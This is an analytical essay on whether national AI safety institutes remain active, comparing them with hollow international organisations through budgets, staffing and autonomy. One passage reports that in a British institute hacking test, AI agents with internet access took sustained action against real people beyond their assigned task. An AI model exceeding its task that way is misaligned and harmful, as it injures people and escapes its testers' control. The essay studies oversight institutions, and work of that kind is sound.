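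### A letter to the Prime Minister

Test results matter more if someone powerful reads them, and there is some rare public evidence that the British institute has such a reader. On 29 November 2026, its two directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks from AI. They published the letter the next day (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), and Burnham cited it to a parliamentary committee that afternoon.

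The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report, summarises the letter, which gives the directors' uncertain judgement about where AI is heading. Companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and the directors thought this had brought AI that improves itself without human involvement "a lot closer in recent months". They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could outrun people's capacity to oversee and control it. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

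So the institute advises the head of government directly, and he was willing to repeat its warnings in public under his own name. That is much more than most research bodies get. A letter like this is evidence that the results of other work reach him, but it would not count as evaluation work by itself because it reports no test of any model.

The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Burnham had asked the institute to publish the letter. If he had kept the advice private, the institute would have done the same work, but outsiders would not have known about it.

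Burnham also asked the institute to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. He offered its expertise to AI companies for independent evaluations and opened up its capabilities to other countries. Some of this work is closer to diplomacy than to testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to take on more kinds of work but warn against overstretching its technical staff. If the same engineers have to draft standards and brief foreign ministries, the institute could produce more documents and hold more meetings while running fewer tests.

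### The other institutes

There is less evidence outside Britain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that ten other countries have set up bodies like the British one. That count may be too high, because a country can belong to the Network without having an institute. Kenya is a member, but *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) found no dedicated AI safety institute or office anywhere in Africa, though Kenya may have created one since. The paper also found that only 26.8 per cent of the African states it measured had taken any concrete action on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI.

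The table lists a dated public output for each member of the Network and for India. It leaves out the Network's joint tests, which several of these institutes have taken part in.

| Member | Body | Dated public output | Test of a named model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | December 2026: results from Zero Energy and the monitoring study | Yes, including before release |
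| United States | CAISSI, inside NIST | Draft guidance on measuring how much help an AI system gives its users, open for comment until February 2027 | Yes in 2025; no public results since June 2026 |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | September 2024: guides to safety evaluation and to red-teaming | No, the guides are advice to testers |
| Singapore | Institute at Nanyang Technological University | February 2025: red-teaming report, published by a different agency | Yes, by the other agency |
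| South Korea | Institute inside a state electronics laboratory | November 2024: opening of the institute | Unknown |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024: launch, with a programme of research grants | Unknown |
| France | INESIA, which coordinates existing public bodies | January 2025: launch | Unknown |
| European Union | AI Office | July 2025: code of practice for makers of general-purpose AI | No, the code is guidance on following the law |
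| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | November 2025: government announces the institute | Unknown |
| Kenya | None as of August 2025 | None | None known |
| India (not a founding member) | IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025: government announces the institute | Unknown |

Only the British and American rows are recent. The dates for Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, the EU, Australia and India are a year old or more, and newer work may well exist. Those old dates reflect thin evidence and don't show that an institute has stopped working, so it would be a serious mistake to code any of these institutes as hollow based on this table.

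"Unknown" also doesn't mean "no". An institute that opened in late 2024 needs time to hire people and buy computing power. A lack of published tests from the Australian institute, which the government announced only a year ago, would be very weak evidence that it is inactive, but it would be strong evidence by 2028.

### When an institute tests in secret

Suppose two careful people have to decide whether the US centre was active in the second half of 2026. They both accept the five signs and have read the same news.

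The stricter of the two coders requires evidence of a particular test. The centre met that standard in September 2025, when it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Since June 2026, when the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing such reports, it has named no model and released no results. It has issued draft guidance, but that isn't a test, so the strict coder marks it inactive.

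The more lenient coder looks for indirect evidence and marks the centre active. In October, Reuters mentioned the centre's role in pre-deployment testing. A month earlier, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, Politico had reported that the White House asked AI companies not to give new models to the British institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. That request would make little sense unless someone in the US government was reviewing new models.

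The lenient coder has the better case, but Politico's report, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri relay it, refers to "US agencies" and doesn't say that the centre was one of them. The reviews could be happening in an intelligence agency while the centre's staff write guidance. The result also depends on the period, because work that the centre published before June could be enough for even the strict coder to call the centre active over the twelve months to December 2026, but would not be enough over the last six months alone.

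A third category is best for institutes that are probably testing but whose results outsiders can't see. A coder should move the US centre from that category to "hollow" only if there is positive evidence that testing has stopped, not just an absence of news. Such evidence might be companies saying that the centre no longer asks for their models, or its testers leaving without being replaced.

The British institute is also secretive to some degree. In September the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to de Zoete asking for urgent arrangements to meet the institute. It had first asked in July, and nobody had confirmed the request for almost two months. This is weak evidence about how much testing the institute does, since a busy organisation can be as slow to answer letters as an idle one. But if a parliamentary committee has trouble getting a meeting, outside researchers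 can't expect to see all of the institute's work.

### When an institute publishes without testing

In September 2024, when it was seven months old, Japan's institute published two guides, one on what to look at when evaluating an AI system's safety and one on red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Counting publications could overstate how much evaluation work the institute was doing, since both guides are about how to test systems.

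Two coders could again disagree if they had only those guides to go on. One would say that neither guide is evaluation work, because neither tests a model. The other would point out that vitality means producing what the mandate calls for, and that the Japanese government set up its institute largely to develop standards and methods for evaluation. On that view, a guide to red-teaming is the right output, and it would count under Gray's 2026 scheme.

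They are answering different questions. The Japanese institute could count as active by Gray's standard and still do little substantive evaluation work. A forecaster has to choose one question before collecting any data. If the question is about testing, a fair rule would count a guide as evaluation work only when a named tester reports having used it on a model. This rule excludes guides that nobody reads, but it will also miss some useful ones because testers don't always cite the guides they use.

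Publication counts can mislead even for institutes that do run tests. On 2 December the British institute published its monitoring study as a technical paper and a blog post, along with AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), which explains to newcomers what monitoring is and what kinds of mistake it can catch. Someone counting web pages would record three outputs that day, although there was only one set of tests. An institute that published all three for every study would look three times as productive as one that published only the paper.

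### When the work happens next door

On 27 July 2026 NIST, the US centre's parent agency, announced a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation. According to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026), it will use exclusive data to grade how well AI models perform in selected areas. "Exclusive" presumably means that developers haven't seen the test questions. That would be valuable, because a model can score well on a public test if its training data included the answers.

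The announcement came about a month after news broke that the centre had to stop publishing its reports on leading models. A coder who searched for "NIST AI evaluation" could easily credit the centre with the platform, while another would credit NIST and leave the centre's own record blank. Because a testing programme is easier to announce than to run, a third might wait until the platform had graded a named model before counting it.

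Evaluation work will often be hard to attribute to the smaller institutes, because several governments built theirs out of existing bodies. France's INESIA coordinates the work of the national cybersecurity agency, a computer science institute, a measurement laboratory and a government data unit. If the laboratory tests a model, the report may carry only the laboratory's name. India planned its institute as a hub with universities and research centres around it. Singapore's designated institute is in a university, but the February 2025 report on four named models came from the government's media and technology regulator and an American nonprofit.

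A workable rule is to credit an institute with any test it designed, paid for or ran, even if another organisation published it, and to count tests by other parts of the government separately. The separate count matters to anyone more interested in the country than in the institute. If the US centre shrank while NIST and the intelligence agencies tested more models, the centre would be turning hollow while the government's ability to test AI grew, and a forecast could be right about one and wrong about the other.

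### When an active institute stops for a while

In August 2026 the British institute reported a bad accident during a hacking test. Its testers had given AI agents access to the internet, as a real attacker would have, and in a small number of runs the agents used it to take sustained action against real people, well beyond their assigned task. The institute stopped its highest-risk hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, describes the changes made before testing restarted. The institute tightened the controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs them. Several teams worked on this with help from the NCSC, and by the end of September the institute could resume most of its evaluations.

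By early September, the institute's most demanding work had fallen sharply from its recent level. Under Gray's table, that would count as decline or stagnation, depending on whether it also held fewer meetings. The cause was a safety failure that the institute had found in its own work and made public, and it spent much of the lost time building a better laboratory. Six weeks after the update, GPT-6.2 Astra was breaking into Zero Energy.

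## Do staff numbers and staff quality predict activity?

Organisations that can attract good staff seem to stay active more often, and organisations with many staff are much less likely to close. But the evidence on quality is indirect, and the evidence on numbers is about survival, and a hollow organisation can also survive. Britain's AI safety institute has about eight times the American centre's budget and publishes far more tests, which fits the idea that better-resourced institutes are more active. But a lack of money doesn't seem to be why the American centre went quiet.

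### Competing for able officials

Trade organisations often share goals and many members with neighbouring organisations, so able officials can choose where to work. Gray argued that the best people go where the city is pleasant and the job is meaningful, and that they then keep the organisation active. For example, they compile statistics on which governments have kept their promises, and they help ministries stay in contact. An organisation that can't hire such people may keep its office and its meetings while its work stalls.

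Her main example is the CARICOM secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana. Consultants were told that it had once attracted the "cream of the crop", but in 2012 they reported that it was struggling to attract applicants for senior posts. It could fill junior posts, but young professionals tended to stay only long enough to improve their CVs. A committed group remained at the top, but many of them were past retirement age and few people in the next generation could replace them.

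The founders put the secretariat in Georgetown to honour Forbes Burnham, the Guyanese prime minister who had helped to create CARICOM. The choice was not obviously bad at the time, because Guyana was not much poorer than its partners. Its income per head in 1960 was $299, compared with $379 in Barbados and $429 in Jamaica. By the time Gray wrote, Guyana was the second-poorest country in the Western Hemisphere, with a murder rate three times that of the United States.

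### Judging staff by their city

Nobody had comparable records of staff quality at seventy organisations, so Gray used the US State Department's hardship pay as a proxy. The department pays its employees extra for working in difficult cities and has listed the supplement for each city every year since 1997. A high supplement suggests that skilled people would rather not live in that city.

| Organisation | Secretariat | Hardship supplement |
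|---|---|---|
| European Union | Brussels | 0% |
| Southern African Development Community (SADC) | Gaborone | 0% |
| Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa (COMESA) | Lusaka | 10% in 1997, 20% in 2007 |
| Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) | Jakarta | 25% |
| CARICOM | Georgetown | 25% in 2007 |
| Mano River Union | Freetown | 50% |

The organisations don't pay this money themselves. It only indicates how attractive the city is, and Gray measured it relative to the other secretariat cities in the same region because organisations there can compete for the same staff. For example, six countries belonged to both SADC and COMESA, so a good official from any of them could apply to either, and would probably prefer SADC's Gaborone to COMESA's Lusaka.

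She then estimated how relative hardship is associated with each of her three codes (alive, zombie and dead). Most of the estimates below compare organisations with the same degree of autonomy, because the effect of having an independent secretariat might otherwise be confused with the effect of being in a nice city.

| Comparison | Coefficient | Standard error | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
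| Zombie rather than alive, ignoring autonomy | 1.846 | 0.54 | 6.3 |
| Zombie rather than alive | 1.671 | 0.64 | 5.3 |
| Dead rather than alive | 1.570 | 0.73 | 4.8 |
| Zombie rather than either of the others | 1.403 | 0.55 | 4.1 |

The last column is e raised to the power of the coefficient. The main result, in the second row, is that one extra unit of relative hardship multiplies the odds of being a zombie rather than alive by about 5.3.

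Multiplying the odds of a zombie year by 5.3 raises its probability by a smaller factor. Suppose an organisation has one zombie year for every four live ones. Its odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25, and a randomly chosen year has a 20 per cent chance of being a zombie year. Multiplying the odds by 5.3 gives about 1.33, or four zombie years for every three live ones, and the chance nearly triples to 57 per cent. For an organisation that starts at 50 per cent, the same multiplication gives 84 per cent.

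The estimate is also imprecise. Its 95 per cent confidence interval is about 1.5 to 19, so the true effect could be modest or very large. The model uses 562 organisation-years, but because secretariats rarely move, twelve years of data on CARICOM contain far less independent information than one year of data on each of twelve organisations.

A bigger difficulty is that Gray does not explain what one unit of relative hardship is. CARICOM averages about one, and in her model a typical organisation at that level is as likely to be a zombie as to be alive. That helps a little with interpretation, but a government still cannot estimate from it how much the odds would improve if it moved a secretariat from a city with a 20 per cent supplement to one with none.

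### What else a difficult city could mean

Being based in a poor or dangerous capital city can hurt an organisation for reasons unrelated to its staff. Ministers may skip meetings there, and Gray accepted that a convenient location attracts visiting officials as well as employees. Bad roads and ports may also reduce trade, which is half of what her coding measures. The variables she lists for her trade model do not include infrastructure, although she thought the model already allowed for it.

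The supplement also reflects what American diplomats dislike. An official who grew up in Lusaka may be delighted to work there.

Founders might also put an organisation in an unattractive city because they never expected much from it. Gray doubted this, since governments would be unlikely to rent a building and hire people for a project they expected to fail, and Georgetown's decline came after the founding. She also controlled for how similarly the members vote at the United Nations, because countries with little in common might be more likely to design a weak organisation. In other checks, she compared organisations within the same region and replaced hardship pay with a measure of each city's air connections. The results barely changed. The flight measure is weak evidence, though, because good connections make a city easier to visit as well as nicer to live in.

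If organisations lose staff to their rivals, those in regions with more competitors should be hollow more often. Gray found no detectable effect of the number of competing organisations in a region on zombie status (coefficient 0.015, standard error 0.11). Unattractive cities are associated with hollow organisations, but it is less clear that competition for staff is the reason.

The hardship measure is no use for comparing AI safety institutes, since skilled people are happy to live in London, Washington, Tokyo and Singapore. The institutes compete for staff mainly with AI companies, often in the same city, so pay and hiring speed are better measures.

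### Large secretariats rarely die

Staff numbers are easier to find than staff quality. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, studied a sample of 150 international organisations between 1815 and 2014. By the end of that period, 89 were still running, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced by a successor and 9 had become part of another body.

The study used survival analysis, a family of methods for studying how long things last when some haven't ended yet. An organisation founded in 1990 and still running in 2014 has lasted at least 24 years, but nobody knows its final age. Leaving it out would make organisations look shorter-lived than they are, and recording it as having ended in 2014 would be wrong. Survival analysis counts it as surviving for those 24 years and makes no assumption about what happened next.

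Debre and Dijkstra used the same kind of model as Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, in which each trait multiplies the death rate by a fixed factor. They split the organisations into those with more than 50 permanent staff and those with fewer. They chose 50 partly because it was about the median and partly because smaller secretariats mostly organise meetings, translate and give legal advice, while larger ones also have people working on policy.

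Over the whole period, organisations with a large staff died at about 23 per cent of the rate of small ones (coefficient −1.460, standard error 0.63). For the years since 1945, the figure was 11 per cent (coefficient −2.220). If 2 per cent of small organisations died each year, about a third would be gone after twenty years, compared with about 9 per cent of large ones at the whole-period ratio.

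Secretariat size was the only significant predictor of an organisation's death in the study's main model. Wars between members, shrinking economies, shifts in power and the number of rival organisations had no reliable effect, and neither did treaty clauses meant to make an organisation flexible. In a version that entered each kind of flexibility separately, voting rules and breadth of purpose also mattered, and their effects changed with the organisation's age. The model could easily have missed real effects because the data included only 36 deaths.

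A large staff did not protect an organisation from being replaced by a successor. For the American AI centre, which has had three names since 2023, reorganisation may be a more likely danger than outright closure.

### Which came first, the staff or the success?

Governments spend more on organisations they value, and also keep them, so a large secretariat could be a sign of support rather than a cause of survival. Debre and Dijkstra said there was "a good argument" for this view, but claimed only that size and survival are correlated.

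Another problem is that exact staff numbers were available for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the gaps were among those that failed. Debre and Dijkstra coded an organisation as small if older reference works gave no indication of a sizeable staff. An obscure organisation that failed early leaves few records, so it could have been coded as small partly because it failed.

They also used the last staff figure on record, which would be misleading if organisations shrank before they died. To check, they went back through old editions of the Yearbook. Most organisations stayed on the same side of the 50-person line throughout their lives, and only two showed a fall in staff, so shrinkage is unlikely to explain the link between staff numbers and activity. Governments may still have given more staff from the start to the projects they cared about.

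In some cases, staff clearly helped to save their organisation. In 2018 the United States announced that it would stop funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, and the agency kept going by persuading other governments to pledge more. After the 2008 financial crisis, officials at the IMF helped to find a new role for the organisation, which many people had thought was obsolete.

However, employees who fight for their organisation's survival may be doing so to keep their jobs. Debre and Dijkstra cite the political economist Susan Strange, who thought international officials would defend their generous pensions. If so, a large staff could make an organisation more likely to become a zombie, because employees would keep it going after it had stopped being useful. Debre and Dijkstra cannot test this, because they count both active and hollow organisations as survivors. Gray's evidence is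 weaker, but it concerns an outcome that is more relevant to forecasting activity.

### Big organisations that died anyway

The same two researchers later looked for exceptions in *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022), which counts an organisation as major if it had at least 50 staff, at least half of the world's states as members, or strong powers such as a court. Of the 126 organisations with at least 50 staff, 6 had died (5 per cent). Only 1 of the 49 with at least 300 staff had died. Of the 381 minor organisations, which had none of the three traits, 124 had died (33 per cent).

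A manual search of the records found 21 major organisations that had died since 1815. The International Refugee Organization had nearly 2,900 international staff in 1949, but governments dissolved it soon afterwards because they no longer saw a need for it. The League of Nations had failed so badly that its members went to the trouble of building the United Nations instead. The Kagera River organisation in East Africa had to evacuate its staff during the war in Rwanda and never recovered.

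The closest parallel to an AI safety institute is probably the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics. It had a large staff and faced no war or collapsing empire, but it closed because its field was changing quickly and UNESCO was competing with it. An AI testing body faces both problems.

Dijkstra and Debre suggest that an organisation's assets protect it when governments can use them for something else. NATO kept its command structure after the Cold War and found new missions for it. The refugee organisation's assets suited only one problem, so governments wrote them off. AI testers' skills are somewhere in between. A government that lost interest in AI safety would still want people who can break into a computer network, but it might move them to an intelligence agency and close the institute.

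The Arab Maghreb Union is also among the 21, although it still has a working secretariat. Dijkstra and Debre count it as dead because they found no meeting of its members since 2007, whereas Gray classifies it as alive in 2013. All three agree that having an open office did not keep it active.

### What the AI institutes spend

ABC News reported in November 2026 that the American centre's $10 million a year was about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. The British budget would therefore be roughly $80 million a year, or about £60 million.

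| | British institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About $80 million (implied) | $10 million |
| Latest move on funding | Extra £120 million, October 2026 | Bill to authorise funding, June 2026 |
| Technical staff | Over 100, reported July 2026 | Not known |
| Models tested | More than 30, reported July 2026 | No public results since June 2026 |

In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government announced an additional £120 million for the British institute's testing, research and work on technical standards. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts this to $161 million, or sixteen times what the American centre gets in a year. The announcement does not give a period for the spending. The money would triple the institute's annual budget if it were spent in one year, but raise it by about half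 if spread over four.

The American centre's supporters are still trying to secure its basic funding. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee had approved a bill to put the centre into law and authorise money for it. The bill would only permit the spending, and Congress would have to provide the money separately. ABC News reported that OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money, an unusual request from a company whose products the centre tests.

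The centre's $10 million budget would pay for only forty AI specialists if each cost $250,000 a year, including pension and office space, and that would leave nothing for computing or outside contractors. The centre has also lost people, including two directors this year. Reuters reported a plan to move three senior officials to the White House, which could remove a large part of the experienced leadership from such a small body.

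The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which runs the British institute, counted over 100 technical staff there in its annual report for 2025–26 (DSIT, 2026). That figure leaves out managers, policy staff and administrators, so it doesn't show what share of the workforce is technical. Thirty models since late 2023 is about one a month.

### How Britain competes for AI specialists

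The British institute pays less than AI companies do, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, but it pays its researchers very well for civil servants. The AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer*, an undated job advert, lists a salary of £230,000 to £240,000, while its *Director AISI*, also undated, lists £100,000 to £162,500. The research chief would earn at least £67,500 more than the director. People who can lead research on the newest AI models are much harder to find than people who can run a government office.

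Pay for non-technical staff is more ordinary. DSIT's *Strategy Lead AI Security Institute*, also undated, advertised a post at £54,415 plus a pension contribution of £15,764. The job required a deep understanding of how Whitehall works.

Slow hiring was another obstacle, because British civil service jobs normally go to the best candidate in a fair and open competition. AI companies usually take about a week from application to first day, according to *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) by the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring. The Commission also wrote in *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* that the civil service "simply struggles to recruit" in fields such as AI.

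The institute raised this problem with the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, in 2024. The law lets the Commission exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. The two bodies tried out a new arrangement called Class Approvals, which let the institute hire a small number of people without asking permission for each one, within agreed limits on the type of job and how it chose them. Candidates still had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews. The institute reported regularly on whom it had hired, and the Commission gradually allowed it more exemptions as the Commission's confidence grew. The Commission publishes the exemptions it approves for senior posts and has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

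The institute has used this route often. DSIT's *Response* to questions about appointments by exception states that many of the department's recent ones were technical staff for the institute. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) includes two senior roles, Head of Testing and Head of Alignment (who leads research on making AI systems do what people intend).

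This supports Gray's theory, because an organisation worked out why able people weren't joining and changed the terms it offered. CARICOM's members could not easily move their secretariat out of Georgetown, but a national institute can raise salaries or shorten its hiring process within months if its government lets it.

### Does size go with output?

The British institute is the larger of the two and has so far produced more. It has a bigger budget, more unusual hiring rules and a much longer list of recent tests. But this compares only two institutes, which also differ in their governments, instructions and access to companies. Testing whether the pattern is real would require budgets and technical headcounts for the other members of the Network.

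Size predicts activity less well when we follow each institute over time, which is the more informative comparison. Britain's institute released Inspect when it was much smaller than it is now. The American centre was also small in 2025, when it was still publishing tests of named models. It went quiet after an instruction from the administration, with no public sign of a budget cut, and a larger staff would have had to follow the same instruction.

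A large institute can also have to stop some of its work. Britain's institute had to suspend its most dangerous hacking tests after the accident in August 2026. A month later, the White House's request to AI companies interrupted the institute's access to new models for 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

Headcount would be a particularly misleading measure for institutes that coordinate other bodies. France's institute could have a handful of employees, which would put it near the bottom of a ranking by staff, and still organise a serious test, because the engineers work for the bodies it coordinates.

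An institute probably needs a minimum number of skilled people to do serious testing. Zero Energy took few resources to run once built, but building it took months of expert work. Above that minimum, extra staff seem to affect how many kinds of test an institute can run at once more than whether it tests at all.

Budgets also follow success, as they may for international organisations. The British government announced its extra £120 million after the institute had tested dozens of models, and after security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic had made ministers more worried about AI. Comparing budgets with the number of models tested in the same year would show a strong relationship even if money had no effect. A fairer comparison would take institutes that started out about equally active and check whether their budgets in one year predict their output two years later.

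Whether experienced people stay may be a better early sign than headcount. Appointments by exception are temporary, and the approval for the British institute's Head of Testing, dated April 2025, runs out after 24 months, in spring 2027. If many of the institute's senior technical staff leave around then, it could be much less capable a year later even with the same headcount, which is roughly what happened to the secretariat in Georgetown.

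## Does independence from governments predict activity?

Organisations that act independently of their member governments shut down less often than closely controlled ones, and donor governments rate their performance higher. But independence predicts less well which organisations become hollow. The British and American AI safety institutes also fit the pattern poorly, because their activity differs even though neither is legally independent and both work close to the head of government. The British institute publishes a great deal, while the American one has stopped reporting on leading models.

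### Why governments hand over control

Political scientists often analyse international organisations with the principal-agent model from economics, in which a principal hires an agent to do something the principal lacks the time or skill to do. Somebody who hires a builder gets a better wall than they could build themselves, but may not be able to tell whether it needed such expensive foundations. In an international organisation, the member states are jointly the principal and the secretariat is the agent. The states gain expertise and efficiency, and their decisions look more legitimate when they come from a common office, but they lose some control over what that office does.

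Scholars disagree about who is more likely to undermine this arrangement. Economists such as Roland Vaubel worry about the agent, because officials who know more than the governments supervising them can use that advantage to enlarge their budgets. The political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore add that bureaucracies with a lot of freedom can start to treat their own rules as ends in themselves. If these scholars are right, governments should supervise secretariats closely.

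Gray expects the opposite, because a secretariat that can act by itself can carry on with its mandate when political moods change. Lall (2017), in *Beyond Institutional Design*, thinks governments are more likely than an organisation's officials to abandon its goal. Governments found an organisation because they all gain from its goal, but some later find the goal inconvenient as circumstances change. A grain-exporting country may sincerely want to end hunger and still object when free food replaces its sales. Officials have less reason to abandon the goal, since an organisation that visibly works finds it easier to raise money.

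### Independence on paper and in practice

An organisation's formal autonomy is the independence its rules give it. *The Independence of International Organizations* (Haftel and Thompson, 2006) identifies the design features that make an organisation independent and explains how to score them. Implemented autonomy is the independence an organisation exercises in practice, which can be much smaller. Many regional bodies, for example, claim powers over their members that they never use.

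Gray measured implemented autonomy, using scores from Haftel (2012), in *Regional economic institutions and conflict mitigation*, a book about whether trade bodies help to keep the peace among their members. The scale runs from 0 to 5:

| Score | What the organisation's central institutions do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | There are none | – |
| 1 | Exist mostly in name | ASEAN, COMESA |
| 2 | Gather information and give advice | ECOWAS, APEC |
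| 3 | Can amend proposals | Andean Community after 1993 |
| 4 | Can veto proposals | European Union |
| 5 | Make the main decisions themselves | – |

An organisation's score can change. The Andean Community, a South American trade bloc, moved from 2 to 3 when it reformed its institutions in 1993. An organisation with a low score can still be active. ASEAN scores only 1, yet Gray lists it among the living organisations.

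The British and American AI safety institutes would both probably score 2 on Haftel's scale, because they test models and give advice but can't block a release. An institute would get the same score whether it could publish freely or needed permission. The scale measures power over decisions, which governments never meant these institutes to have, so it doesn't measure the kind of independence they might lose, such as the freedom to publish.

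### Gray's estimates

Gray's results on autonomy are strong for dead organisations and fairly weak for hollow ones. The estimates below compare organisations whose secretariats are in equally attractive cities.

| Comparison | Coefficient | Standard error | Size of estimate ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead rather than alive | −7.380 | 2.24 | 3.3 |
| Zombie rather than alive | −2.923 | 1.49 | 2.0 |
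| Alive rather than either of the others | 3.676 | 1.43 | 2.6 |
| Dead rather than either of the others | −6.084 | 2.51 | 2.4 |
| Zombie rather than either of the others | −1.363 | 1.54 | 0.9 |

A negative coefficient means that more autonomous organisations are less often in that state. The first row is clear evidence that dead organisations have less autonomy than living ones. The estimate in the second row is only just significant at the usual threshold, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −5.8 to almost exactly zero. In the last row, the standard error is larger than the estimate, so we can't tell from the data whether autonomy has any effect.

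The last result is weak partly because the final model compares zombies with living and dead organisations combined. According to the first two rows, an autonomous organisation is less likely to be a zombie than to be alive, but more likely to be a zombie than to be dead, so the two tendencies partly cancel out.

Gray's measure of staff quality, the attractiveness of the headquarters city, shows almost the reverse pattern. In the separate models, an unattractive city significantly predicts zombies but not deaths (coefficient 0.867, standard error 0.52). If both measures work as intended, a lack of autonomy is the better predictor of death and an unattractive city is the better predictor of becoming hollow. However, 562 organisation-years is a small sample for that conclusion. When Gray left out the city measure and could use 949, the link between autonomy and zombie status was clearer (−3.081,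 standard error 1.24).

Converting these coefficients into probabilities would be a mistake because the units don't seem right. If autonomy ran from 0 to 5 in the regression, as Gray describes it, each step up the scale would divide the odds of being dead rather than alive by about 1,600. For the Andean Community, gaining the right to amend proposals would have been enough to do this. If Gray had rescaled the variable to run from 0 to 1, each of the five steps would divide the odds by about 4.4, which is much more plausible, but the article doesn't mention any rescaling. Another possibility is that hardly any autonomous organisations died, which can make estimates from this kind of model far too large. The ratios in the last column of the table are the same whatever the units, so they are safe to use.

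Low autonomy in practice may also be a symptom of decline as well as a cause, because an organisation that has stopped meeting can't amend or veto anything and will tend to score low. Gray had a good reason for scoring practice instead of treaty text, since governments might deliberately write weak rules for an organisation they don't want to succeed. Haftel's dataset covered 25 organisations and Gray's covers 70, but the article doesn't explain how the others got their scores.

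### Lall's fifty-three institutions

Lall studied a different group of organisations and a different outcome. Five governments (Britain, Australia, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden) had rated the international bodies they fund on criteria such as results, cost control and openness. Together, the ratings covered 53 institutions, mostly in development, health, education, the environment and humanitarian aid. The five sets of ratings agreed moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.49, so they don't seem to mainly reflect each government's favourites.

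To measure autonomy in practice, Lall surveyed the heads of all 53 institutions and read their accounts. Each institution could earn up to one point for each of six things:

- its staff propose new policies;
- its staff draft the budget;
- its staff set the agenda for the governing body;
- the governing body decides by majority vote, so that no single state has a veto;
- a large share of its donations comes from outside governments;
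- it earns a large share of its own income, for example from sales or interest.

Lall then scored formal autonomy on the same six points, using the institutions' written rules.

Each extra point of autonomy in practice was associated with a performance rating 0.111 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 (standard error 0.032). The figure for formal autonomy was 0.018 (standard error 0.022), statistically indistinguishable from zero. The number of staff had no detectable effect on performance in the same model. A large secretariat may therefore help an organisation survive without improving its performance.

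Formal rules seem to matter somewhat to how an organisation works, and Lall slightly overstates the case in concluding that they have little bearing on it. The correlation between the two kinds of autonomy was 0.35, which the article describes as not statistically significant. But by an ordinary test with 53 institutions, a correlation that large would appear only about once in a hundred times if the two were unrelated, so it should count as significant. Formal rules still leave most of the variation unexplained, and in almost four-fifths of the institutions the two scores differed by at least a point after rounding.

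Governments may also give organisations more independence because they perform well. Lall surveyed the organisations' heads between September 2013 and January 2015, after the governments had published their ratings, and a government that has just rated an organisation highly is more likely to leave it alone. To address this, Lall looked only at the part of autonomy that could be predicted from the technical difficulty of an organisation's work, and the link with performance remained. This method works only if technical difficulty affects performance solely through autonomy. That seems doubtful, because Lall measures technical difficulty partly by whether senior managers have advanced qualifications in their field, and well-qualified managers probably do better work anyway.

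Lall's study measures something closer to effectiveness than to activity, and every institution in its sample still existed and was important enough for donors to review, so it can't show whether autonomy keeps an organisation from becoming inactive. It does show fairly convincingly that anyone assessing an organisation's independence should check who runs it from day to day as well as read its charter.

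### Two food agencies in Rome

Lall's best illustration is a pair of UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Food Programme (WFP). Both have nearly every state as a member, about 4,000 full-time staff and a mandate to improve food security, and their founders gave both a lot of independence on paper. But the WFP had the eighth-highest rating of the fifty institutions that the British and Australian governments reviewed, and the FAO had the fifth-lowest.

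Under the FAO's constitution, the director-general proposes policy and the governing bodies decide most things by majority vote. In practice, committees of government delegates write the programme, and nearly every decision needs consensus. One senior official told Lall that "the rules say one thing, but member states do something else". Food exporters, above all the United States, blocked plans for a world food reserve because they feared it would push prices down. The FAO ended up compiling statistics, giving advice and writing voluntary guidelines, which threatened no one's interests. For most of its history, the FAO has devoted about a fifth of its spending to administration, compared with an average of 7 per cent at the WFP.

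Staff at the World Food Programme (WFP) write their own plans and budget, and member states mostly approve them. During the Cold War, the staff won approval for food projects in Cuba and Vietnam even though the United States, WFP's biggest donor, objected. American officials often chose not to block the consensus because they expected to lose a vote.

The WFP may be rated better partly because delivering food is easier to organise and count than ending hunger. Non-government funding explains little of the gap, since it made up 15 per cent of the WFP's contributions over a decade and 12 per cent of the FAO's.

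The FAO never went dormant, and an observer counting its meetings and documents would have found it busy, but governments had steered it towards work that couldn't embarrass them. An AI safety institute would look similarly busy if it issued guidance on how to test models but no longer reported on the models themselves.

### Friends outside government

Lall traces the WFP's freedom largely to its partners. The WFP delivers food through about 1,250 charities and other non-governmental groups, which rely on its work and have their own influence. The United States once opposed buying food near the people who needed it, because American farmers wanted the business. CARE and Save the Children lobbied in Washington and helped change that position. Partners can also publicise a government's interference or replace money it withholds.

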